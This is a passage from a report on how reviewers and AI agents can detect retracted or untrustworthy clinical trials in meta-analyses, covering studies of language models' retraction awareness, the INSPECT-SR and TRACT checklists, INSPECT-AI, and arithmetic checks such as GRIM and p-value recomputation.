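The reason for a retraction matters too. Bakker and colleagues report that between 22% and 54% of retractions, depending on the study, are due to problems with data or methods. Others are for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the result may be real. By default, an agent should exclude retracted studies, as Cochrane does. If the reason was duplicate publication, the agent should look for the other copy before concluding that the evidence is gone. An expression of concern means that a study may be unreliable, so the agent should run a sensitivity analysis to see whether its conclusion changes without that study.

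Step 6 comes from advice to human reviewers, whose work takes so long that a journal may retract a trial before they finish. Bakker and colleagues recommend checking every included study again just before publication. An agent that finishes in half an hour gains little from a second check, unless it relies on a stored copy of the database. But people save and share its reports, and a report from last year may cite a trial that a journal has since retracted. Xu and colleagues saw this happen with some Cochrane reviews that had been updated to remove retracted trials. Journals later retracted other trials in those reviews.

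### Retracted trials inside sound meta-analyses

An agent can rely on a retracted trial even if none of the papers it cites has been retracted. If a journal retracted trial D, the fabricated trial in the first worked example, the meta-analysis that pooled it would still report a risk ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.99. An agent that checks only the papers it cites would find no retraction notice on the meta-analysis and would repeat the 0.78.

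This is why step 5 is needed. The agent has to open the meta-analysis and find which trials it pooled, because its reference list also includes papers that it excluded or only discussed. If one of the pooled trials has been retracted, the agent can look for an updated review or recalculate the result without that trial. Xu's team showed that the published data are usually enough to do this recalculation.

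The agent can't assume that the review's authors have already made the correction. Avenell and colleagues emailed authors about 86 publications affected by retracted trials, giving details of those trials, but the emails led to corrections in only nine. For each publication, they randomised whether to email one author or up to three, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. Authors who didn't answer got up to three emails.

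Writing to more authors brought more replies (62% against 40%), but copying in the editor made little difference (52% against 48%). Neither step led to more corrections, and corrections were no more likely when the retracted trials had badly distorted the findings. Avenell and colleagues concluded that databases and journals should mark affected publications until their authors resolve the problem. An agent could do this itself by telling the reader that a meta-analysis includes a retracted trial and that nobody has published a corrected result.

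### What language models remember about retractions

A language model can answer a question about a paper from memory, meaning what it absorbed in training, or by looking the paper up. On retractions, memory is poor, partly because of what goes into the training data. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. A model trained on it would often see the study but not the withdrawal. (Gracia relied on an AI model for the readings, and did not test whether models trained on this collection repeat the retracted findings.)

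Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers in September 2024 and asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the others had attracted lesser warnings or public criticism. All had received a lot of media or online attention, so their problems were well known. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The team then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. About two thirds of the answers were yes or positive.

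This doesn't quite show that the model couldn't identify the retractions, since nobody had asked about them. A claim in a retracted paper may also be true for other reasons. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access whether 161 papers from the same set had been retracted. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

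| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The three models tended to recognise the same retracted papers, so they were not just guessing. But they often got the reason wrong and invented details of the retraction notice. When they said that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they had only searched the text they were given. When Thelwall asked the same question about a large set of sound papers, again using titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers.

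Another test produced many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how, in 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 132 references to 21 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the anaesthetist who ran the starch trials, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The average chatbot therefore flagged fewer than 25 papers correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than a quarter of its warnings were false.

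The chatbots seem to have guessed partly from Boldt's reputation. Suspicion of his work is reasonable, even where no journal has retracted it. But an agent should say that it distrusts a trial because of who ran it, and not report a retraction that never happened. Three months later, Metze's team asked seven of the chatbots the same question again and got vaguer answers, such as calling a paper "worth double-checking".

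Most of these models are now old, and none of the three studies includes a repeat with newer ones. Newer models may identify more retractions from memory, but they would still need a lookup to catch those published after their training data ended.

### What happens when AI tools can search

A tool with search can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it may not do so. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five that journals had just retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why.

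| Free tool | Papers with all five answers right, of 15 | Papers that appeared in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three, all products made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on their own databases, which aren't regularly synchronised with sources such as PubMed. OpenEvidence, which the team analysed separately, gave good topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers, and it had data on only some of the 15. When the team repeated its questions, the correctness of the answer changed 3% of the time for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

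The scoring was strict, since a tool failed on a paper if it got any of the five answers wrong. But it was also generous, because a tool that never found the retracted paper passed the overview questions. With only 15 papers, the difference between eight and six means little. Paid versions might have done better, and Labenbacher's team did not repeat the retraction test on later versions.

Tay's smaller tests, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, give a better idea of why tools fail. Tay tried several research tools on two retracted papers from 2020. The retraction of one, on scientific mentoring, had drawn a lot of attention, while hardly anyone had discussed the other paper.

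| Tool | Famous retraction | Quiet retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warned | Warned |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | Warned | No warning |
| Elicit | Warned | Did not find the paper |
| Undermind | No warning | Warned |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| Scite assistant and SciSpace | No warning | Found the paper only after special effort |

The general deep research agents did best because they searched the open web and found Retraction Watch's article. Ai2 Scholar QA seems to have relied on what later papers said about the study. That is a weak safeguard, since Bakker and colleagues found that over 94% of the biomedical papers that cite a study after its retraction don't mention the retraction. Undermind gave a warning only when the title it had on file included the word "retracted". Scite's index marked the famous paper as retracted, but the assistant's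 answer didn't include the warning.

Two papers are too few to rank the tools, and neither was a clinical trial. The deep research agents may also do worse on retracted trials, because most have had even less publicity than Tay's quiet example, and an agent answering a question about a drug might read dozens of papers without searching for news about each one. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a separate 2025 test with 93 retracted articles on stem cells, 84 of which turned up in answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok.

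AI tools can also miss retractions in uploaded files. Tay gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM a PDF of the retracted paper and asked for a summary. None of the summaries mentioned the retraction, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across every page.

Models can use the information well when the task requires it. In October 2026, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. With no labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each version had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models (Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B) were right 99% to 100% of the time. Gracia's test used corrections to laws and asked about their status, whereas Tay asked only for a summary. The two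 tests suggest that a program should do the lookup and attach the warning to the citation itself, so that it appears whether or not the model mentions it.

Tay reports that Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant already remove retracted papers before they reach the model, and the reference managers Zotero and EndNote warn users about them. Removing retracted papers is the safest default for a medical answer, but an agent that never receives a retracted trial can't tell the reader that a well-known meta-analysis depends on it.

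Developers could measure the problem with a score that *Dead Science Walking* proposes:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{U}{\max(1, C)}$$

Here *C* is the number of citations that support a claim, and *U* is the number of retracted papers that the system cites as support without a warning. The score is easy to compute but easy to do well on. By the paper's estimate, a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 because retracted papers are rare. One retracted trial among 100 supporting citations would still leave a score of 0.99, even if the whole conclusion rested on that trial. Citing a meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial wouldn't lower the score. A better measure would also count those meta-analyses and report the share of answers whose main conclusion depends on retracted evidence.

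### What a perfect lookup would miss

VITALITY gives the best estimate of how much human reviewers could have caught. Of the 847 reviews that pooled retracted trials, 324 (38.3%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of those trials. Those reviewers could have found the retraction by looking it up, although some would have needed a final check just before publication. The other 523 came out before any of the retractions.

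Retraction notices that didn't exist when those 523 reviews were written exist now, so an agent answering a question today could in principle catch the problem in all 847 meta-analyses by checking the trials inside each one. Most catches would not change the conclusion, since removing the retracted trials changed statistical significance in only about one in six of the meta-analyses.

The harder limit is that journals can take years to retract a trial. Half of the retracted trials in VITALITY had been in print for more than 21.3 months before retraction. A quarter were retracted in less than 12.1 months, and another quarter took more than 89.8 months, or about seven and a half years. So among trials that journals will eventually retract, a lookup one year after publication would miss about three quarters, and a lookup after seven years would still miss about a quarter. A clean result is therefore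 least informative for recent trials, which are often the ones users ask about.

The delay may be even longer for trials that reviewers rely on. Bakker and colleagues cite a study of retracted pharmacy papers in which papers cited by systematic reviews took 7 years to be retracted, compared with 3.2 years for the others. Influential papers may be harder to retract, or papers that take longer to retract may have more time to collect citations.

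Reporting a problem doesn't guarantee a quick notice. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* reports that researchers alerted journals in 2019 to 172 papers connected with one group of trials. Where editors acted, their notices appeared on average five years after publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, citations of these trials peaked 45 to 65 months after publication whether or not there was a notice. So the typical notice came when citations were already near their peak, and it had little effect on them afterwards.

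Many doubtful trials may never get a retraction notice. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), assessors had some or serious concerns about the authenticity of roughly 30 of 95 trials from Cochrane reviews. If only about 2 in every 1,000 papers that a system cites are retracted, as the baseline score of 0.998 implies, a sample of 95 trials would probably contain none. Even if journals retract trials several times as often as other papers, a lookup would flag very few of the 30. Unless nearly all of the assessors' doubts were mistaken, journals have looked into only a small share of the untrustworthy trials.

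When a check finds nothing, an agent should report "no retraction or expression of concern found", with the date of the check, and shouldn't trust the trial any more because of that result.

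## What does trustworthiness screening look for?

Reviewers need good grounds for excluding a trial they doubt when no journal has retracted it. Cochrane has had a policy on such trials since 2021. In 2025, researchers working with Cochrane released INSPECT-SR, a tool for deciding which trials the policy applies to.

### Cochrane's policy on problematic studies

According to Cochrane's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*, reviewers must exclude a problematic study from the review and must not count its results towards the findings. Slides on the policy hosted by the National Academies give one exception, which applies if the problems are resolved.

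A reviewer who doubts a trial usually starts by writing to its authors. If their answers don't resolve the doubts, the reviewer excludes the trial, gives the reasons, and reports the concerns to the journal that published it. Removing a trial from a published review takes longer. Cochrane allows this only when the review authors update the whole review, because removing one trial can change the statistical model, the certainty ratings and the conclusions.

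Cochrane at first introduced the policy without recommending a method. Its guidance acknowledged several ways of spotting problematic studies but left each team to choose its own. A team could apply stricter standards to a trial whose result it disliked than to the others, and readers might never know.

### The 21 checks

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is meant to give every team the same checks. The original list had 116 candidates, but 40 required individual participant data, a trial's row-by-row records, which reviewers seldom have. After a test on published studies, 69 checks remained. Researchers and potential users then scored each one for usefulness, and 29 got at least 7 out of 9 from at least 80% of the 134 people who completed the final round. A series of meetings reduced these to 21.

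Reviewers answer each question with "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable", and "yes" always means a possible problem. The examples in the table do not come from the tool.

| Check | Question | What a "yes" might look like |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **Notices after publication** | |
| 1.1 | Has a journal retracted the study? | A retraction notice |
| 1.2 | Is there an expression of concern or other relevant notice? | A warning that an inquiry is under way |
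| 1.3 | Do the team's other studies have such notices? | The lead author has six retractions |
| **2** | **Conduct, governance and transparency** | |
| 2.1 | Are there concerns about ethical approval? | The paper names no ethics committee |
| 2.2 | Is registration late or missing? | The team registered the trial after enrolling patients |
| 2.3 | Do the paper and the registration differ in important ways? | A different main outcome |
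| 2.4 | Is the recruitment implausible? | More patients than the hospital treats |
| 2.5 | Are the methods implausible given the resources? | Two unfunded doctors scan 500 people every week |
| **3** | **Text and figures** | |
| 3.1 | Is there copied content, or text that doesn't fit the study? | A results table identical to another trial's |
| 3.2 | Are there manipulated or duplicated figures? | The same image for two different patients |
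| **4** | **Results** | |
| 4.1 | Do the data conflict with the eligibility rules? | An 80-year-old in a trial for people under 65 |
| 4.2 | Are the group sizes implausible given the allocation method? | Groups of 80 and 120 from a method that keeps them equal |
| 4.3 | Are any baseline data implausible? | Hundreds of adults of almost the same weight |
| 4.4 | Do figures, tables and text disagree? | 12 deaths in a table and 15 in the text |
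| 4.5 | Is the number of patients lost to follow-up implausible? | Nobody drops out of a five-year trial |
| 4.6 | Do participant numbers change without explanation? | 100 enrolled, 5 lost, 97 analysed |
| 4.7 | Are any outcomes or effects implausible? | A vitamin that prevents 90% of deaths |
| 4.8 | Are the averages or variances of whole-number data impossible? | An average of 2.33 children in ten families |
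| 4.9 | Are there errors in the statistical results? | A p-value that doesn't match its test |
| 4.10 | Do the data imply any other contradiction? | One-year results six months after the trial began |
| 4.11 | Do different papers on the trial describe it differently? | Staff know the treatments in one paper but not in another |

The quick and decisive checks come first. Forty people tested a draft of the tool and took a median of 45 minutes per trial, so a review of 20 trials would add about 15 hours' work for each reviewer. Nearly all the testers thought their judgements were reasonable, but this is weak evidence that the judgements were right.

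### From answers to a judgement

Reviewers rate each domain as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns", then rate the whole trial on the same scale. The overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain rating, and "some concerns" in several domains can justify an overall rating of "serious concerns". A reviewer who reaches "serious concerns" at any point can stop the assessment there.

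Unlike RoB 2, INSPECT-SR has no fixed rule for turning answers into domain ratings. A retraction will usually be enough for "serious concerns", but a single "yes" to another question may not be. A program therefore can't calculate the rating, so an agent would have to make the judgement itself or leave it to a person.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people independently screen every eligible trial before anyone assesses risk of bias or extracts data. Reviewers then exclude trials that raise serious concerns. They keep those that raise some concerns but run a sensitivity analysis.

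Suppose trial D, the fabricated trial in the first worked example, reported no dropouts, and its author registered it three months after the first patient supposedly joined. Suppose also that no journal has published a notice about it. A reviewer would answer "yes" to check 2.2, perhaps "yes" to 4.5, and might doubt that the treatment cut the risk by 59% (4.7). Reasonable reviewers could rate the trial either "some concerns" or "serious concerns". With "some concerns", readers see a risk ratio of 0.99 without trial D and 0.78 with it, while with "serious concerns" they see only the 0.99.

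A false alarm would do less harm in this example. If trial B, which is genuine, also had "some concerns" because of late registration, restricting the analysis to trials A and C would give 1.03 (interval 0.78 to 1.35), which is less precise but still close to no effect. A false alarm does far more harm when the flagged trial is the only one on its question.

Reviewers can act on impossible numbers without deciding whether anyone cheated or waiting years for a university inquiry. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* stresses that they need no proof of deliberate wrongdoing. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using the tool as a test for fraud or reading its ratings as accusations. An agent should likewise report that "the recruitment figures are implausible", not that the trial is fake.

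*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cochrane endorsed INSPECT-SR in October 2025. Cochrane presented the tool to review authors in an online session in March 2026 (Cochrane, *INSPECT-SR*, 2026). When a published review may contain problematic trials, Cochrane now encourages its authors to do a full update and apply a tool "such as INSPECT-SR", leaving the choice of tool to them.

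### Two earlier checklists

Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023) proposed TRACT for the same purpose in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*. They drew on several years of experience assessing problematic trials and piloted the checklist with a panel that included health professionals, reviewers and journal editors.

Trustworthiness checklists can be harsh in practice. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a fertility review, applied TRACT to 14 trials for which it had a full paper but no individual participant data. It failed any trial with a major concern in even one domain, and all 14 failed, especially over registration, sample size or the main outcome. The review used a different tool on eight trials with individual data and excluded only one, because that trial had a history of retractions.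 Researchers who share their data may well be more trustworthy, but a rule that fails trials for a single lapse will also fail many genuine ones. INSPECT-SR avoids such a rule.

The team behind Cochrane's ivermectin review developed the other checklist, the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA). Mo and colleagues list its six domains: retraction, prospective registration, ethics approval, plausibility of the author group, adequacy of reporting, and plausibility of the results. In the first update of their review, the team used RIA to exclude more than 40% of the candidate trials. INSPECT-SR covers most of the same ground but has far more detailed questions about results, which make up 11 of its 21 checks. Its guidance also warns against some checks found in other tools, such as penalising trials that recruited fewer patients than planned. Honest teams often miss their targets and admit it,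 and a forger can avoid the penalty by reporting the planned number.

### Trying the checks on 95 trials

Before choosing the final questions, Wilkinson and colleagues tested 72 candidate checks on the 95 trials from Cochrane reviews described earlier. To see how ordinary reviewers would cope, they chose assessors who understood trial methods but did not need to be fraud specialists. For 23 of the 50 reviews, the assessor had little or no familiarity with the topic. A second person checked each assessment.

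The full list was too long for routine use. Assessors spent more than three hours on 42% of the trials and less than 90 minutes on only 26%.

They ended up with some concerns about 24 trials and serious concerns about 6. Only two of these 30 trials had a retraction notice or expression of concern at the time, so looking up these notices would have missed the other 28.

If reviewers removed all 30 trials, 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) would have no trials left. That share is exaggerated, partly because the study was limited to meta-analyses of five trials or fewer (one with six was included by mistake), and 27 of the 50 contained just one trial. If assessors doubted those single trials as often as the rest, single-trial meta-analyses would account for eight or nine of the 11. Reviewers following INSPECT-SR's advice would also exclude only those of the 30 trials with serious concerns and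 test the effect of the others in a sensitivity analysis.

Removing the doubtful trials did not change statistical significance in any of the meta-analyses that still had trials left. Their estimates moved little on average but became less precise. These results probably understate the effect of screening, because so many of the affected meta-analyses had dropped out of the comparison.

#### Which checks went with concern

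Trials that failed any of 11 particular checks were more likely to raise overall concerns:

- implausible outcomes or treatment effects
- implausible baseline data
- disagreements between figures, tables and text
- results that were not internally consistent
- withdrawals that did not fit the disease, patients' ages or length of the trial
- recruitment too fast for the stated period
- recruitment too high for how common the disease was locally
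- too few staff for the work described
- signs of unethical practice
- no prospective registration
- generic wording in the statistics section

The link was strongest for implausible outcomes. But the same person answered the checks and gave the overall verdict, so the list shows what made assessors suspicious, which may differ from what distinguishes false trials from real ones. All but the last item have a close counterpart in INSPECT-SR.

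The most common failures were mainly signs of ordinary poor practice. Assessors marked 81% of trials as failing or possibly failing to make their data public, 69% as lacking a statement of who did what, and 56% as lacking prospective registration. A check that most trials fail can't do much to identify the false ones. INSPECT-SR keeps the registration check but has no question on data sharing or contributors' roles.

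#### Infeasible and misapplied checks

Assessors could rarely carry out some checks. They could not compare variability across an author's other studies for 99% of trials, look for extra data in patients' case records for 98%, examine patterns of final digits across an author's papers for 90%, or compare dropout numbers across an author's trials for 84%. All but the case-record check require a reviewer to gather many other papers and extract their data, which is tedious for a person but might suit an agent.

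Assessors also misused some of the statistical checks. They reported failures or possible failures in the outcome tests for about a fifth of the trials, seemingly in part because they recalculated results from rounded figures and expected an exact match. They flagged 28% of the trials for suspicious differences in variability between groups, using a test that gives too many false positives when data are skewed. Some of the 30 doubtful trials may therefore be trustworthy.

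The study can't provide a rate of false alarms or missed fakes, because nobody knows how many of the 95 trials were false. Retractions would be a poor guide to which ones were. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the decision to retract is partly arbitrary, so a tool that raises concerns about an unretracted trial may be right. Researchers could test the checks on trials that an inquiry has proved false, but undetected fakes may look different.

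### Tests of AI screening

The most direct test so far covers four of the 21 checks (1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.2). *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces INSPECT-AI, a tool that helps reviewers with these checks. After the reviewer uploads a paper, the tool works in five steps.

1. Ordinary software extracts the title, authors, references and DOI.
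2. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, finds the registration number and the dates of recruitment, with a short explanation for each.
3. The tool looks up the paper in the Retraction Watch database and on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. It looks up the trial in public registries.
4. Fixed rules turn the findings into suggested answers. If the registration date is later than the start of recruitment, for example, the suggested answer to check 2.2 is "yes".
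5. The reviewer accepts or changes each answer and gives the overall rating.

Thirteen volunteers tried the tool in October and November 2025, and members of the research team added their own assessments. The reviewers' final answers matched the tool's suggestions in 444 of 514 cases (86%).

| Check | Reviewer changed the tool's answer | Papers on which all their reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Retraction | 11 of 129 (9%) | 15 of 18 |
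| 1.2 Other notices | 5 of 127 (4%) | 16 of 19 |
| 1.3 Team's other studies | 20 of 128 (16%) | 17 of 18 |
| 2.2 Registration | 34 of 130 (26%) | 8 of 18 |

The 86% is probably too high, because reviewers saw the tool's suggestion before giving their own answer. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some accepted its answer on retractions without checking the publisher's website as instructed. Many of the papers also had known problems, so the results may not apply to a typical set of trials. Still, reviewers also disagreed with each other, which suggests that the questions are part of the difficulty. Eight people assessed one paper, and their overall ratings ranged from "no concerns" to "serious concerns".

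The figures are weak evidence of how well language models judge trustworthiness, because Gemini only extracted details from the text and the rest of the screening relied on databases and fixed rules. Gemini was also an old model by then, and the paper includes no test of a newer one. The model cost just $1.34 for the whole pilot.

Markovic and colleagues mention one earlier attempt: Au and colleagues used GPT-4o in 2025 to semi-automate TRACT. No published study appears to have tested a language model on all 21 INSPECT-SR checks, or a current model on any of them. In July 2026, Mo and colleagues wrote that existing tools for text, images, statistics and registration still worked separately.

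Ordinary software covers a few more checks. bayesma, a package for the statistical language R, calculates answers to 4.3, 4.6, 4.8 and 4.9 from numbers the user enters. A person has to answer the other 17. Together, bayesma and INSPECT-AI provide some automation for eight of the 21 checks.

### Which checks could an agent carry out?

An agent that can search, open web pages and run code should be able to attempt nearly all of the checks. The ratings below are estimates based on what each check requires, because few of the checks have been tested with AI.

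| Checks | What the agent needs | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.2 Notices | The DOI and retraction databases | Good |
| 1.3 Team's other studies | Reliable identification of authors | Good at finding notices, weaker at telling namesakes apart |
| 2.1 Ethics | The approval statement | Can spot a missing statement but seldom confirm a real one |
| 2.2 Registration timing | The registry record and recruitment dates | Good for dates, uncertain for what they imply |
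| 2.3 Paper against registration | Earlier versions of the registry record | Promising |
| 2.4, 2.5 Recruitment and resources | Facts about the hospital and the disease | Promising, but easy to get wrong |
| 3.1 Copied text | The full text of other papers | Partial |
| 3.2 Figures | Specialised image-comparison software | Poor without it |
| 4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 4.10 Contradictions | Careful reading and simple arithmetic | Good |
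| 4.3, 4.8, 4.9 Statistical checks | Code and correctly extracted numbers | Good for the calculation |
| 4.2, 4.5, 4.7 Other implausible results | Knowledge of what is normal in the field | Uncertain |
| 4.11 Other papers on the trial | A search by registration number | Good where the papers are open |

Mo and colleagues suggest running automated checks first and prioritizing the flagged trials for INSPECT-SR. This would save human reviewers time, but if a trial's text and arithmetic raise no flags, reviewers might never check whether its hospital could have found so many patients. Saving time matters less for an agent, so it has less reason to skip these checks for any trial that matters to its answer.

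#### Registration

An agent can find the trial's registration number, confirm that the record describes the same trial, and compare the registration date with the start of recruitment. Deciding how much a delay matters is harder. Human reviewers agreed on fewer than half of the papers in the INSPECT-AI study, and an agent that rejected every trial without prospective registration would have discarded about half of the 95 Cochrane trials. The agent should instead report the facts, such as "registered 14 months after recruitment began", and treat them as one reason for concern among several. Many older trials have no registration because journals did not yet require it.

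Comparing the paper with the registration takes more reading. The COMPare project did this by hand for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found an average of 5.4 undisclosed new outcomes per trial, as Mo and colleagues report. Such changes are far more often a sign of biased reporting than of fabrication. An agent should therefore look for differences that are hard to explain innocently, such as a trial that was registered at one hospital but reported as taking place at another.

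#### Author history

Researchers who fabricate data often publish many trials, so a team's earlier retractions are a useful warning. Reviewers can also use those retractions to question a trial that no journal has investigated, as Zarychanski's team did with Boldt's early starch trials.

The main danger is blaming the wrong person. INSPECT-AI flagged one paper because an author shared a name with a computer engineer listed in the Retraction Watch database. It flagged another because of a correction that only concerned a missing acknowledgement. An agent can avoid many such errors by matching workplaces, fields and co-authors, and by reading the correction or retraction notice. It won't avoid all of them, since Markovic's team could not link 109 of 875 authors (12%) to an OpenAlex author record.

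Even a correct match can be unfair to a junior co-author who knew nothing of the fraud. Mo and colleagues warn that signals based on authors and institutions are especially prone to unfair attribution. The candidate list for INSPECT-SR included a question about the country where the trial took place, but the final tool omits it. An agent forming its own impression might still use country as a shortcut, so its instructions should rule that out.

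#### Recruitment

To judge recruitment, an agent needs the trial's enrolment rate and an estimate of how many suitable patients were available. Trial H, the fabricated trial in the second worked example, would have to report about 4,000 patients. If its author claimed to have enrolled them at one hospital in 18 months, the rate would be about 220 a month. If local health statistics suggest that the hospital treats only 150 such patients a month, the claim is impossible, even if every patient agreed to take part.

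Human assessors found such checks difficult without knowledge of the field. An agent could search for hospital sizes and disease rates in any specialty, which may give it an advantage over a reviewer who doesn't know the topic. It could also use the wrong figure or invent one, so it should show its sources and arithmetic. A forger can defeat the check by claiming that 20 hospitals took part, although the agent could then look for records that they did.

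#### Copied text

People can rarely check for copying by hand, because they would have to know which of thousands of papers to compare. Wilkinson and colleagues doubted that the check was practical without automation, unless both papers were in the same review. An agent could search for distinctive sentences and unusual sets of numbers, but it would miss matches in papers behind paywalls. It would also need to ignore standard descriptions of methods, which honest researchers reuse. Identical results tables from supposedly different patients are much stronger evidence. A forger can now ask a language model for fresh wording, so the absence of copied text is little reason to trust a trial.

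## Can the reported numbers show that a trial is false?

Several INSPECT-SR checks are calculations that anyone can run on a trial's published tables. Some can prove that a number is wrong, but not that someone invented it. A false alarm can therefore mean either flagging a correct number or mistaking an honest error for fraud.

### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose 25 patients each rate their pain with a whole number from 0 to 10, and the paper reports their average as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of ratings can produce 3.47.

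Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this arithmetic into a general check, whose name stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. If a paper prints the average *M* of *N* whole numbers to two decimal places, the total must lie between

$$N(M - 0.005) \quad \text{and} \quad N(M + 0.005)$$

For the pain scores, that range is 86.625 to 86.875. It contains no whole number, so the average is impossible.

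The check works best on small groups. With 25 people, only about 25 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly wrong average has about a 75% chance of being impossible. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more it is practically zero. The typical trial in the 95-trial exercise had 71 participants, or about 35 in each of two groups, which is small enough for the check to be useful. It usually doesn't work on large trials, which carry the most weight in a meta-analysis.

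GRIM can check larger samples when results are reported as percentages, because a percentage printed to one decimal place is a fraction with three. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. A related test called GRIMMER finds impossible standard deviations, and the free R package scrutiny runs both tests.

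Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers, of which 71 had numbers they could test. About half of the 71 contained at least one apparently impossible value. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying papers and received the data, or enough detail to check, for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors. The causes they found were ordinary, such as counting excluded participants, selecting the wrong spreadsheet cells, and copying numbers incorrectly. The other 12 papers may have had worse problems, since an author who invented data has good reason not to share it.

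GRIM gives false alarms when the reader misunderstands how the researchers calculated the average:

- **The data may not be whole numbers.** Researchers often record age in whole years, but they can also calculate it from dates of birth.
- **The score may combine several ratings.** If each patient's pain score is the average of three ratings, there are 75 ratings in all, and 3.47 becomes possible (260/75 = 3.467).
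- **Some patients may not have answered.** If only 19 of the 25 did, 3.47 is also possible (66/19 = 3.474).
- **The paper may have dropped a zero.** With 16 patients, an average of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

Experts make these mistakes too. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each man gave one rating and found averages that seemed impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible.

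The result can also depend on the rounding rule. The same commentary discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people per group and average self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest possible averages are exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78, so the commentary counts both printed values as borderline failures. Both values pass under Brown and Heathers' rule, which allows an exact 5 to round either way. The journal later retracted the trial over concerns about its data and p-values, so the stricter rule happened to flag a bad paper. The lenient rule is still the safer default for an agent because software packages round differently.

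### Recomputing a p-value

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance alone were at work. When a paper prints the average, standard deviation and size of each group, a reader can recalculate it. The first step is to divide the difference between the averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{SD_1^2/n_1 + SD_2^2/n_2}}$$

In an example from Brown and Heathers, two groups of 44 people have averages of 5.36 and 4.77, with standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.22. The difference is 0.59 and its standard error is 0.256, so *t* is 2.31 and the p-value is 0.02. If someone mistyped the first average as 5.63, *t* would be 3.36 and the p-value about 0.001, which would not match the reported 0.02.

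Readers shouldn't expect an exact match, because the authors calculated their p-value before rounding the averages. In this example, the unrounded figures could give any p-value from about 0.021 to 0.027. If the paper had printed only one decimal place (5.4 and 4.8, with both standard deviations 1.2), the range would be 0.005 to 0.064, and the reader couldn't tell whether the result was significant. Some of the failures that assessors reported in the 95-trial exercise probably came from ignoring rounding. A program should calculate the range and flag only reported p-values outside it.

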